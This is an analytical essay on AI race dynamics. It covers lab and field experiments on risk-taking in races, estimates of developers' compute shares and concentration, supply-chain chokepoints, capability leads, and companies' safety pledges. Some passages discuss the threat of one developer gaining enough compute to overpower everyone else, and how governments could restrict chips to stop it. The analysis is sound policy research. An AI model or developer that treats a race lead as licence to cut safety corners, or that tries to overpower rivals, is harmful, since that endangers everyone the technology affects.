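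After these results, Fernández Domingos and Han searched the data for other patterns, which makes chance findings more likely. The clearest pattern is that players tended to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. The coefficient is about 0.6 in the two fullest regressions. For a player who had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe therefore nearly doubled if the opponent had chosen Unsafe. A 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe would rise to about 65 percent.

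In the regression planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the coefficient falls to 0.28, just short of significance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect lasting differences between pairs, although a pair could also have become reckless because its members copied each other.

The evidence on leads is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each extra step of lead lowered a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter in one full regression (p = 0.048). In the other full regression, the reduction was about a fifth and was not statistically significant (p = 0.113). The two regressions differ only in whether they control for the player's first choice.

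The pattern also disappears for leaders who had just played Unsafe. For them, the summed coefficients link a longer lead to slightly more Unsafe play. One reason may be that people get ahead in this game by playing Unsafe, so the leaders include many of the most reckless players. The paper's title therefore overstates what its data show.

A lead may thus make the leader more careful and its rival less careful, as the Δ/e rule also predicts. But the experiment suggests this only for a leader that was already being careful, so it gives no reason to expect a developer that got ahead by cutting corners to stop.

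### Why a losing player was safe

In this experiment, a setback hit only the player who had won or tied, whereas an AI catastrophe would also hit the developers that lost. Fernández Domingos and Han analysed a version of the game with four strategies, including two that copy the rival's last move. At 90 percent risk, the only equilibrium is for both players to start Safe and then copy each other. Against an Unsafe rival, a player using this strategy stays half a step behind for the whole race and so never faces the setback. Deliberately losing protects the player in this game, but it would not if the winner's accident killed everyone.

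Each game had only two players, so the experiment cannot show whether a third or fourth would have made the others more reckless. Players also gained their leads through their own choices, so those ahead differed from those behind in past choices as well as in position, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the lead. The players were individuals competing for £2, without the investors, regulators, safety staff or reputations that influence a company's decisions.

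### Races with an assigned lead

Economists have run cleaner tests of how a lead affects a patent race, where players spend money to reach a discovery first. In Kassab and Xie (2025), *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, 94 people played 470 two-player races to reach 16 points of knowledge. Each player could buy 0, 1 or 2 points a round, and some started 2 or 4 points ahead. Players who started ahead won about 95 percent of the time. In the longer races, players bought an average of 1.65 points a round when tied, 1.47 when ahead and 0.84 when behind. The two players together therefore bought less when one had a lead, mostly because the follower cut back.

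Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2014), in *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, also assigned starting positions, and varied how much profit two firms could keep when they were level. When level firms earned less, they invested more in getting ahead, while firms that were behind invested less in catching up. An older patent race experiment by Zizzo, *Racing with uncertainty* (2002), fits less well, because leaders invested no more than followers close behind them.

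Followers gave up in Kassab and Xie's races but not in Fernández Domingos and Han's, and the cost of competing may explain why. Investing in a patent race costs money even if the player loses, so a player with poor chances saves money by stopping. In Fernández Domingos and Han's races, unsafe play cost nothing unless the player won or tied, so a player who was behind had little to lose by trying it. AI developers face both kinds of choice. A company far behind might stop buying chips because they are expensive, but still skip safety tests because that saves money.

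Studies of professional competitors suggest that they take the most risk when their rivals are close. *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) found that people just behind the leaders took greater risks, and that risk-taking was lower further down the ranking. *Competition and Risk-Taking* (Gürtler, Struth and Thon, 2022) studied 130 races in biathlon, which combines skiing and shooting. Athletes with more and closer rivals skied faster before the last round of shooting, although the extra speed made them miss more targets.

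If AI developers behaved the same way, a short lead would be more dangerous than a long one. But an athlete who gives up loses only a prize, while a government that expected to live under the winner's rule might take its greatest risks when far behind.

A leader's caution may depend on how closely its risks are linked to its rival's. In *Risk-Taking Tournaments*, Nieken and Sliwka had paired participants choose between a safe and a risky strategy. They found that these choices depended on the size of the lead and on how closely the outcomes of the two risky strategies were linked. If both gambles succeed or fail together, a leader can protect its position by taking the same gamble as its rival. Developers that use similar methods may be in that situation, so a lead would do less to make them careful.

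### Contests with more rivals

In *No guts, no glory*, Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015) varied the number of rivals in a contest where taking risks never helps. Each of 192 students started every round with 100 units and could bet any part of them in a lottery with a 20 percent chance of winning. A win paid four times the bet, or ten times in one version of the contest. The group member with the most units at the end of the round won a cash prize.

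The best bet is zero. In a group of four, a player who bets less than the other three wins whenever those three all lose their bets, which happens 51 percent of the time (0.8³). But the average bet was 17.8 units in groups of two and 36.7 in groups of four. The prize was twice as large in groups of four, so expected earnings per person were the same. The average bet rose above 50 when players in groups of four also learned how many units each round's winner ended up with.

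More rivals therefore made people more reckless, even though they gained nothing by it. Models of AI races leave out this kind of error because the developers in them take risks only when they benefit. The experiment had 40 students in each condition, which made only 20 groups of two and 10 groups of four. It also can't separate the effect of adding a third player from that of adding a fourth, where the models disagree most.

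In *The effect of competition on risk taking in contests* (2018), participants competed in groups of two or eight, and their only decision was how much risk to take. Risk-taking rose most when a group had eight players and small differences in performance strongly affected who won. The number of developers may therefore matter more in a race where a slight edge decides the outcome.

Adding rivals can also make each competitor try less hard. Aghion and colleagues report that in a patent race run by Isaac and Reynolds in 1988, each player invested less when there were more contestants, but the group as a whole invested more. If AI followed the same pattern, adding developers would make each one invest less, but the technology would still advance faster.

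### Role-playing the AI race

Other researchers have given up experimental control to get closer to real AI politics. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues draw on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams play two states and two technology companies. Each turn, every team divides up its research effort and takes up to two political actions, some in secret. A facilitator then decides the outcomes, including how safe an advanced AI system turns out to be. An earlier paper on the project, *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), drew lessons from 30 games and presented the method as a way to find critical decisions and gaps in research.

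The companies in Intelligence Rising usually ended up racing. They stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Teams stole one another's models and methods so often that leads were hard to keep, and several teams often reached the most advanced AI at the same time. When one bloc was about to win, the other often used military force to stop it from deploying its system. Governments usually had to impose agreements to slow down, and even then deception was common.

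Unlike Fernández Domingos and Han's race, the game includes outcomes in which everyone loses. Many of its players also knew the subject. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked, or were training to work, in AI development or governance.

These are still recollections, not measurements. The three facilitators helped design the game, decided how its events turned out and then wrote up the lessons. They had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games, and they do not report how often each outcome occurred. Many players came from groups already worried about AI risk, so they may have acted out the race they expected. The standard game has four teams, so it offers no comparison between races with few and many competitors.

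### The missing experiment

None of these studies varies both the number of developers and the size of the lead while exposing everyone to the same disaster. A modified version of Fernández Domingos and Han's race could. The experimenters would form groups of two, three or four and give one randomly chosen player no lead, a short lead or a long lead. A setback would wipe out the whole group's earnings. In one version, its probability would depend only on the winner's Unsafe choices, and in another, on everyone's.

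Each player would also need something to lose apart from the prize. Under the present rules, a Safe player facing an Unsafe rival expects to earn only about 5 units, so a shared disaster would hardly hurt the loser. The experimenters could fix this by giving everyone 50 units at the start, which a disaster would destroy. They could also fine the losers in some groups, to see whether people take more risks when losing is worse.

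Such an experiment could test whether leaders become safer in proportion to their lead, and whether each player's recklessness peaks at two players or keeps rising as groups grow. It would be fairly cheap. Three group sizes and three leads make nine combinations, and 70 groups in each would require 1,890 people. Paying each person up to £7, the most that Fernández Domingos and Han offered, would cost at most £13,230. Repeating the race with people who decide on model releases at AI companies would be harder to arrange, but it would show whether they behave like online volunteers.

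## Measured shares of compute and markets

Outsiders who compare AI developers have to estimate their compute from power figures, cloud bills and a leaked memo. In the most recent attempt, *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated how much compute five American developers were using at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving customers.

| Developer | Millions of H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of the five | Share of the world |
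|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 28% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 26% | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 19% | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 16% | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 10% | 4% |

The last column assumes that 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide, a figure from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Chip makers had sold about 20 million by then, but buyers need time to install them. About 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, but only about 12 million if it takes two.

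In that May analysis, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's operating compute, OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent, and the top five developers probably used less than half. The newer figures imply shares of 11, 18 and 38 percent if chips take one quarter to install, which is consistent with the May estimates. If installation takes two quarters, the shares are 15, 24 and 51 percent, so whether the top five use less than half depends on how fast data centres install their chips.

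### From gigawatts to chips

OpenAI's compute is the easiest to estimate because the company has disclosed the power capacity of its data centres: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To turn power into chips, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's new chips each year match the mix that Nvidia was selling. The mix matters because a megawatt runs about 690 H100-equivalents if the servers hold H100s and about 1,210 if they hold Nvidia's newer GB200s, based on the power figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

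Epoch AI also estimated OpenAI's chip count by dividing its reported 2025 cloud spending of $16.3 billion by the likely rental price of a chip. This gave 1.64 million chips, close to the 1.74 million estimated from power. There is a small chance that OpenAI's power figure includes cooling and other overheads, and the true count could then be not much above 1 million.

The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. It comes mainly from a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, about three-quarters of OpenAI's. OpenAI's estimate of a rival's capacity, given to its own investors, could easily be biased. Anthropic's reported cloud spending was only 42 percent of OpenAI's, though cheaper chips or a late surge in capacity could explain why it trailed further in spending than in capacity. As a check, Epoch AI estimates that one Amazon campus in Indiana, widely reported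 to have been built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100-equivalents, and Anthropic rents many other chips elsewhere.

For Google and Meta, it is hard to work out which parts of the company use the chips. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world's total, of which perhaps 4 million were running. The company says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. DeepMind shares the other half with uses such as recommendation systems, although some of the cloud share runs DeepMind's Gemini models for business customers. Epoch AI's best guess is that DeepMind gets less than half overall. Meta also splits its chips between its frontier lab and the systems that choose what people see on Instagram.

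### An index that depends on its boundary

If the five developers were the whole market, their shares would give a Herfindahl-Hirschman Index of

28.4² + 25.8² + 19.4² + 16.3² + 10.0² ≈ 2,220

which corresponds to 4.5 equal firms. Epoch AI's rougher figures from May give almost the same result. Taking DeepMind at 1.9 million, Meta's lab at 1.1 million, OpenAI at 1.7 million, Anthropic at 1.0 million and xAI at 0.65 million, the index is about 2,270. It also barely changes within the newer margins of error. Moving DeepMind from the bottom of its range to the top, with the others at their central estimates, takes the index from about 2,220 to 2,450, though it moves DeepMind from third place to a clear first.

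An index of 2,220 is above 1,800, the level above which US merger authorities call a market highly concentrated. But the minimum score for five firms is 2,000, which occurs when they are all equal in size. Nearly all of the 2,220 therefore comes from the decision to count five firms, and the remaining 220 shows only that the five are fairly evenly matched.

Measured as shares of the world's 16 million operating H100-equivalents, the same five stocks contribute only 325 to the index, the level that about 31 equal firms would produce. This figure assumes that every other user has a negligible share. If ten equal firms used all the remaining compute, the index would be about 700, which is still low.

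The right boundary depends on the danger being assessed. The five-firm figure leaves out the Chinese developers, but it is the better guide to racing, which happens among developers close enough to overtake one another. The rest of the world's chips also matter to the danger that one developer could overpower everybody else, because their owners could use some of them against the leader. How quickly they could do that is uncertain, since many of those chips are committed to long contracts or to running other businesses.

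### Owners and tenants

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from cloud companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google had about 25 percent and Meta about 10 percent, which leaves roughly 36 percent for Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. Even if those three had equal shares, the index of ownership would be at least 1,150, more than three times the contribution from the five developers' use.

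An AI developer can use large amounts of compute that another company owns. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an xAI data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of the larger Colossus 2 nearby. xAI still owns the buildings and chips, and Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year, more than twice its total cloud spending in 2025.

Counting Colossus 1 alone as compute used by Anthropic would raise Anthropic's end-2025 total from 1.19 to 1.49 million H100-equivalents and cut SpaceXAI's from 0.62 to 0.32 million. The five-firm index of use would rise from 2,220 to about 2,360, while the index of ownership would not change. Anthropic would also depend on SpaceXAI, a direct competitor, for a fifth of its compute. Whether SpaceXAI could use this as leverage depends on the contract's length and on how fast Anthropic could find chips elsewhere.

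A legal cap on compute would therefore restrain different companies depending on whether it limited ownership or use. Google would be the first to reach a cap on ownership, and OpenAI might never reach it. A cap on use would affect OpenAI among the first, while Google could stay under it with millions of chips in reserve. Google could give DeepMind about two and a half times as much compute, without buying more chips, by taking back everything it rents out or uses for other products. It would lose a great deal of revenue, so this is what Google could do in an emergency rather than a forecast.

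Compute looks far more concentrated by country than by company. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Those two shares alone give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 5,280, higher than the 5,000 that an even split between two countries would give. A coalition led by the United States would start with most of the world's AI compute, however company shares changed.

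### Could two firms end up with most of it?

OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. Epoch AI illustrates what would happen if OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20 percent and kept growing at that pace. Their share after t years would be

20% × (4/3)^t

On this path, the two companies' combined share of compute would reach about 41 percent after two and a half years and 84 percent after five, which Epoch AI rounds to 80. If they split that evenly, each would have about 40 percent. In the earlier illustration of resistance to a leader, 33 percent was already too much if only half of the remaining strength would oppose it. Compute is only one part of strength, but either company could hold a worrying share of it within a few years.

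The projection depends heavily on the growth rates. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth in computing power sold each quarter at 2.5-fold a year. If this continues, the world's total stock will eventually grow at the same rate. Two firms that quadrupled their computing power every year would then go from a combined 20 percent of the stock to 80 percent in about three years. If they only tripled it each year, they would need more than seven and a half years.

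Recent spending fits the faster half of that range. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that its compute spending is growing fourfold a year, while OpenAI's is growing threefold. Spending is an imperfect measure of computing power because new chips do more for each dollar, but the price of renting a chip for an hour rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026.

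The formula reaches 100 percent after about five and a half years, and the share cannot grow further. Well before then, the two companies would run short of other people's chips to rent and could grow only as fast as factories produced new ones. To keep quadrupling from there, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from about $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. Money may not be the first constraint, however. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), Epoch AI looked at Anthropic's construction plans and judged financing unlikely to stop the growth in the near term.

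Rivals would also respond. Google and Meta can move their own chips to their frontier labs, and SpaceXAI plans to expand Colossus 2. Faster growth by those three would use up the world's spare compute sooner but divide it among more companies.

### Why costs favour a few developers

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, argued that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one firm could serve everybody more cheaply than several could. Training a model costs a great deal once, and serving another customer then costs little. If F is the yearly cost of developing models, c the cost of serving one customer and q the number of customers, then

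average cost = F/q + c

Suppose development costs $10 billion a year and each customer costs $50 to serve. A company with 500 million customers has an average cost of $70 per customer, while one with 100 million has an average cost of $150. The smaller company has to charge about twice as much, accept losses or find an investor willing to cover them.

Vipra and Korinek described other advantages of size: a company that already makes one model can make related ones more cheaply, early leaders are hard to dislodge, and data, chips and skilled staff are scarce. They expected strong competition behind the frontier, where training costs less. They also worried that a dominant developer could extend its power into the businesses that build products on its models, and thought it might need to be regulated like a public utility.

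Serving customers has turned out to cost more than assumed. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute to run models for users and the other half for research and training. If its costs divide the same way, doubling the number of customers lowers the cost per customer by a quarter. If running costs were negligible, the cost per customer would fall by half. But training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year, so it is getting steadily harder for a small company to stay at the frontier.

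Five developers were still in the field at the end of 2025, two years after Vipra and Korinek wrote. That is some evidence against a rapid move to monopoly, but three of the five are now part of much larger companies that can cover their costs. Those costs could still reduce the number of developers once the parent companies are no longer willing to pay them.

Market shares are even less certain than shares of compute. Akimitsu calculates a concentration index of about 1,150 from usage on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many companies' models. In July 2026, every provider had less than a fifth of the usage, and Chinese open models accounted for about two-thirds of it. Yet Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI firms together earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. OpenRouter probably attracts people who shop around for cheap models,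 so its figures are a poor guide to the whole market. Usage is a better measure than revenue of whose models people have come to rely on, but revenue is a better measure of who can afford the next data centre.

### The layers underneath

However many developers there are, they nearly all draw on the same few suppliers. Akimitsu calculates or compiles a concentration index for successive layers of the supply chain:

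| Layer | Largest supplier or suppliers | HHI | Equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud services | Top three, 63% | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software | Top three, 74% | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Largest firm, about 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | ASML, 100% | 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Gallium production | China, 99% | 9,804 | 1.0 |

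High-bandwidth memory feeds data to the processor beside it, and advanced packaging joins the two into a working AI chip. Extreme-ultraviolet lithography prints the processor's finest features, and the Dutch company ASML makes all of the machines that do this. Taiwan, home to the chip manufacturer TSMC, produces 92 percent of the most advanced processors.

Finished AI chips come from slightly more sources. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives Nvidia about 65.5 percent of the computing power shipped in the last quarter of 2025, with Google a distant second. Its figures for five suppliers give a Herfindahl-Hirschman concentration index of about 4,800, close to that of a market split equally between two suppliers. Akimitsu cites analysts who put the leading firm's share at 86 percent. The two estimates may treat the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data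 centres differently.

Akimitsu argues that for many of these inputs, losing the supply is a greater danger than the higher prices people usually fear from a monopoly. If an input makes up a fraction θ of a product's cost, a small percentage rise in its price raises the product's cost by θ times that percentage. Suppose gallium were a thousandth of a chip's cost. A tenfold increase in its price would make the chip less than 1 percent more expensive, but the chip could not be made without gallium. China required licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024.

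Investment would ease some of these bottlenecks. Gallium is a by-product of refining alumina, the raw material for aluminium. Western refineries process about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium in it. They could recover more by adding equipment, without a new mine, but building a second ASML would be much harder.

In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) measured concentration in business relationships. They ran automated searches of public documents from November 2022 to October 2026 and used a language model to identify who supplied, funded or partnered with whom. Among 3,677 companies, the best-connected tenth held about 80 percent of the ties. Compute and hardware were the most concentrated part of the supply chain. The 740 companies there were as concentrated as 18 companies with equal shares would be, compared with 28 for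 models and 38 for data.

These figures count relationships, so a small pilot project can count as much as a $10 billion chip order. The searches also began from 36 large model developers, which favours companies close to them. Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is rising, but their measures are inconsistent. The best-connected tenth of companies has gained share, but the number of companies with equal shares that would give the same level of concentration has also grown, which points to less concentration.

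### Shared points of failure

A shared point of failure is a part whose loss would stop many otherwise separate systems. Suppose four developers each have their own chip supplier, and each supplier has an independent 5 percent chance of shutting down in a given year. The chance that all four developers lose their supply in the same year is 0.05⁴, or 1 in 160,000. If all four buy from one such supplier, the chance is 1 in 20. The concentration index for the developers themselves is 2,500 in both cases, so it does not reflect the difference in risk.

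Nvidia comes closest to that position in Cen and colleagues' map. When they divided the network into clusters of closely linked organisations, Nvidia had compute ties to 165 actors outside its own cluster. AMD was second, with 48.

A developer can depend on a single site as well as a single company. Central estimates put about 40 percent of Anthropic's compute at the Indiana campus at the end of 2025. Colossus 2 has since grown to 1.5 million H100-equivalents, nearly as much as OpenAI used across all sites at the end of 2025. A fire, power failure or attack at one site could now remove a large part of a developer's capacity.

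Losing a chip factory would have a slower effect. AI chips last for several years, so developers could keep running the ones they had, but nobody could add many more. Whoever had the most chips when the disruption began would stay ahead until production recovered. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply shocks as the United States.

A model can also be a shared point of failure, for example when hospitals, banks and power companies all use it. Vipra and Korinek list this systemic risk among the dangers of a concentrated market.

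Yet the same narrow supply chain gives outsiders a way to stop a dangerous developer. A company that quadruples its compute every year needs a constant supply of new chips, and a few governments acting together could cut off that supply. This works best before the developer has the chips it needs, because it does little about chips already installed.

### What a share of compute leaves out

H100-equivalents measure theoretical peak speed. Real work also depends on memory and on how quickly chips exchange data, where the newest hardware has improved more than its peak speed suggests. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Two developers with equal stocks of H100-equivalents could therefore run very different numbers of agents. Mertens and colleagues' estimates for models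 below the frontier suggest that better algorithms widen the gap further.

Shares of total compute also don't show how developers use their chips. OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training in 2025, or roughly 0.87 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. Anthropic spent more than half of its compute budget on research and training, so it may have had at least 0.6 million H100-equivalents for that work. If Anthropic's proportion was 73 percent, the two companies would have had equal research compute, even though OpenAI used nearly 50 percent more compute in total. Research compute matters more than total compute for the risk of a sudden jump in capability, but developers seldom publish it.

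It is also not always clear whose compute to count. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on chips that may amount to another quarter of OpenAI's stock. Epoch AI follows each company's accounting. It leaves those chips out of OpenAI's total because OpenAI did not pay for them and, before 2026, booked only a fifth of the revenue they earned. It includes similar chips in Anthropic's total because Anthropic pays for them and books all the revenue. A regulator who used these figures would count much the same activity differently for the two companies.

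The danger can also grow while a developer's share stays constant. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 11 percent of the world's operating compute, or 1.74 million H100-equivalents. If the world's stock tripled every year for three years, the same share would be about 47 million. A company could therefore stay within an 11 percent cap and still end up with 27 times the compute, enough to train and run far more capable systems than it had when the cap was set.

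## Measured capability leads and what leading companies did with them

A developer's share of compute gives only a rough idea of whether its models are ahead. Researchers can look more closely by comparing scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI abilities. Epoch AI merges many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a gap in points can stand for a length of time:

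lead in months = 12 × gap in points / 14

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and two days later Epoch AI gave it a record score of 174 in its newsletter. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had held the previous record, 169. The five-point gap equals 4.3 months of progress at the usual pace. But on 17 November Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable 5.2.

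Anthropic was therefore about four months ahead of OpenAI's previous model, but it held the top score alone for only about eight days. The formula compares only released models, not those a rival is about to release. The eight-day figure is more useful to a developer that hopes to slow down without losing first place.

Converting points into months also depends on the pace of progress. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported, Claude Fable 5 took first place with 161 points, one ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro. The record then rose 13 points in about five months, or about 31 points a year. At that pace, a five-point gap equals less than two months. But two record scores are weak evidence of a new trend, and the think tank IFP notes that Epoch AI's tests showed no recent speed-up as of August. Even at the old pace, a two-point error in the gap would put the lead anywhere between 2.6 and 6 months.

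The runner-up may also differ from one test to another. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* describes Fable 5.2 overtaking Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The choice of test can therefore affect the result of the Δ/e rule, which uses the runner-up's enmity.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

Public rankings cover only models that testers can use. Anthropic did not release Claude Mythos 5 to the public, so independent testers could not evaluate it, as DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude's Benchmark Problems* points out. Fable 5, the version for general use, was also hard to test because its safeguards blocked some questions. Testers could count blocked questions as failures or pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis recorded Fable 5 falling back to the older model on about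 8 percent of tasks. The resulting scores measure the capability available to customers, which may be lower than what Anthropic's own researchers have.

A company can also be far ahead in one dangerous skill while tied with rivals on the general index. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber only to approved security customers. PYMNTS reports that the model found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox during testing.

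Epoch AI's index may have ranked the wrong company first for months. According to the Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October 2026 that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June, and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic did not take first place on the index until June. If Amodei is right, Anthropic led for up to four months while the public scores showed it behind. He could be wrong, since OpenAI may have had unreleased models he didn't know about.

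### The distance to China

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese, so they trail the leading American models by at least as much.

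If the best Chinese models are 6 to 12 months behind, as Amodei says, they trail by 7 to 14 points at a rate of 14 points a year. With the frontier at 174, they would score between 160 and 167, at least as high as OpenAI's best model in June. Amodei gives this range while explaining why a delay is costly to his company, so he has a reason to make the leads sound short.

These figures can go into the Δ/e rule from the race models. In his September essay, Amodei argued that slowing down enough to gain "even an extra year or two" for alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. If full safety took that long and the closest rival's enmity were 0.5, the leader would need a lead of 6 to 12 months. An American leader may have that lead over Chinese developers, but not over other American ones. This fits Amodei's plan, which relies on companies in democratic countries coordinating to slow the pace.

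In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project (2026) argues that a year or two is far too little, because making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead over China. If full safety took six years, a leader facing an enmity of 0.5 would need to be three years ahead, and no one has that lead. Lifland would therefore pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement.

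### Why cheaper training may not close the gap

Every year developers can train a model of a given ability for less money. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, trace this to cheaper computation and better algorithms. An investment i buys a quantity of computation, f_h(i), and the algorithms f_a turn that computation into performance:

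performance = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions improve over time. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

Falling costs let followers afford abilities that were once too expensive, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. The leader also gets more from the money it already spends, which they call the performance effect, so it has advanced further by the time a follower reaches its old level.

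The figures that Pilz and colleagues cite allow a rough estimate of how long a follower takes. Computation per dollar doubled about every two years, and better algorithms halved the computation that language models needed every 10 to 25 months. Together these made a dollar go between 2.0 and 3.2 times as far each year. If g is this yearly factor and the leader spends R times as much as the follower, then

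years behind = ln R / ln g

A developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would be about 2 to 3.4 years behind, assuming that both know the same methods and the ratio of their budgets stays fixed. Pilz and colleagues note that leaders have historically raised their spending faster than others and keep some of their methods private, both of which lengthen the delay. The delay disappears if the leader publishes its trained model.

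The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. Under the formula, a developer with a seventh of its rival's compute would be 1.7 to 2.9 years behind, but Amodei estimates that Chinese models are only 6 to 12 months behind. National totals are a poor guide to individual developers' compute, which may explain part of the difference. Chinese developers may also learn a great deal from American models, in which case a larger share of the world's chips gives a smaller lead than the formula implies.

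The value of a lead depends on the task. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so the leader has almost nothing left to gain and followers can catch up. Where models compete directly, as in financial trading, a small advantage can bring a very large reward. A three-month lead could therefore be harmless in one field and decisive in another.

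Pilz and colleagues expect the biggest spenders to discover dangerous abilities first. The time before others can build the same abilities is a chance to prepare, for example by using the leader's model to repair software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. In biotechnology, attacking may be so much easier than defending that even a far better model would not help enough. A lead helps the public in this way only if the leader tells others what it has found. Pilz and colleagues want governments to require such warnings, so that the public depends less on the leader's good intentions.

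### Why Anthropic wants to lead, and what OpenAI promised

The case for a safety-minded leader assumes that it would use its lead for safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains how Anthropic's strategy of having careful developers at the frontier is meant to work. He wants a "race to the top" and denies that the aim is to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. This race works partly through hiring. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

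Amodei admits that the strategy works better for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic leads others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. He thinks this is a poor trade because even the best current practices are badly inadequate. He also points out that, by Amodei's account, a company in second place can still set an example. The strategy therefore requires Anthropic to be competitive, but it does not justify a long lead or an outsized share of the world's compute.

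In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI before it did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI was worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for precautions. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

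If OpenAI kept this promise, two rivals could become one project without government intervention, but OpenAI itself would judge whether the other project was safe enough and close enough to AGI. IFP reports that leaders of both OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI will fully automate AI research and development by 2028. That milestone is different from AGI, but near enough to raise the question of whether the two-year test is met. OpenAI has kept competing, and by mid-November its newest model had caught up with Anthropic's. OpenAI can easily defend this by pointing to the tie, because the promise applies only when another project gets close to AGI first. The Charter is therefore least likely to require assistance in a close race, when assistance would be most valuable.

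OpenAI defends its record by pointing to its restraint. The Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) quotes OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois, who said the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models. OpenAI representatives also told reporters they had talked with Anthropic, Google and others about pausing development.

### What became of Anthropic's promise to pause

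Anthropic made a more direct promise in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) explains that the company committed not to train or release models above certain levels of risk without the required protections. That could have required it to stop while its competitors carried on. In February 2026, Anthropic published a third version of the policy, which dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally.

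The change became one of three accusations that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, made against Anthropic in November. According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), the Center also says that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that does the work of building better AI, while presenting it to investors as a core advantage. The third accusation is that Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

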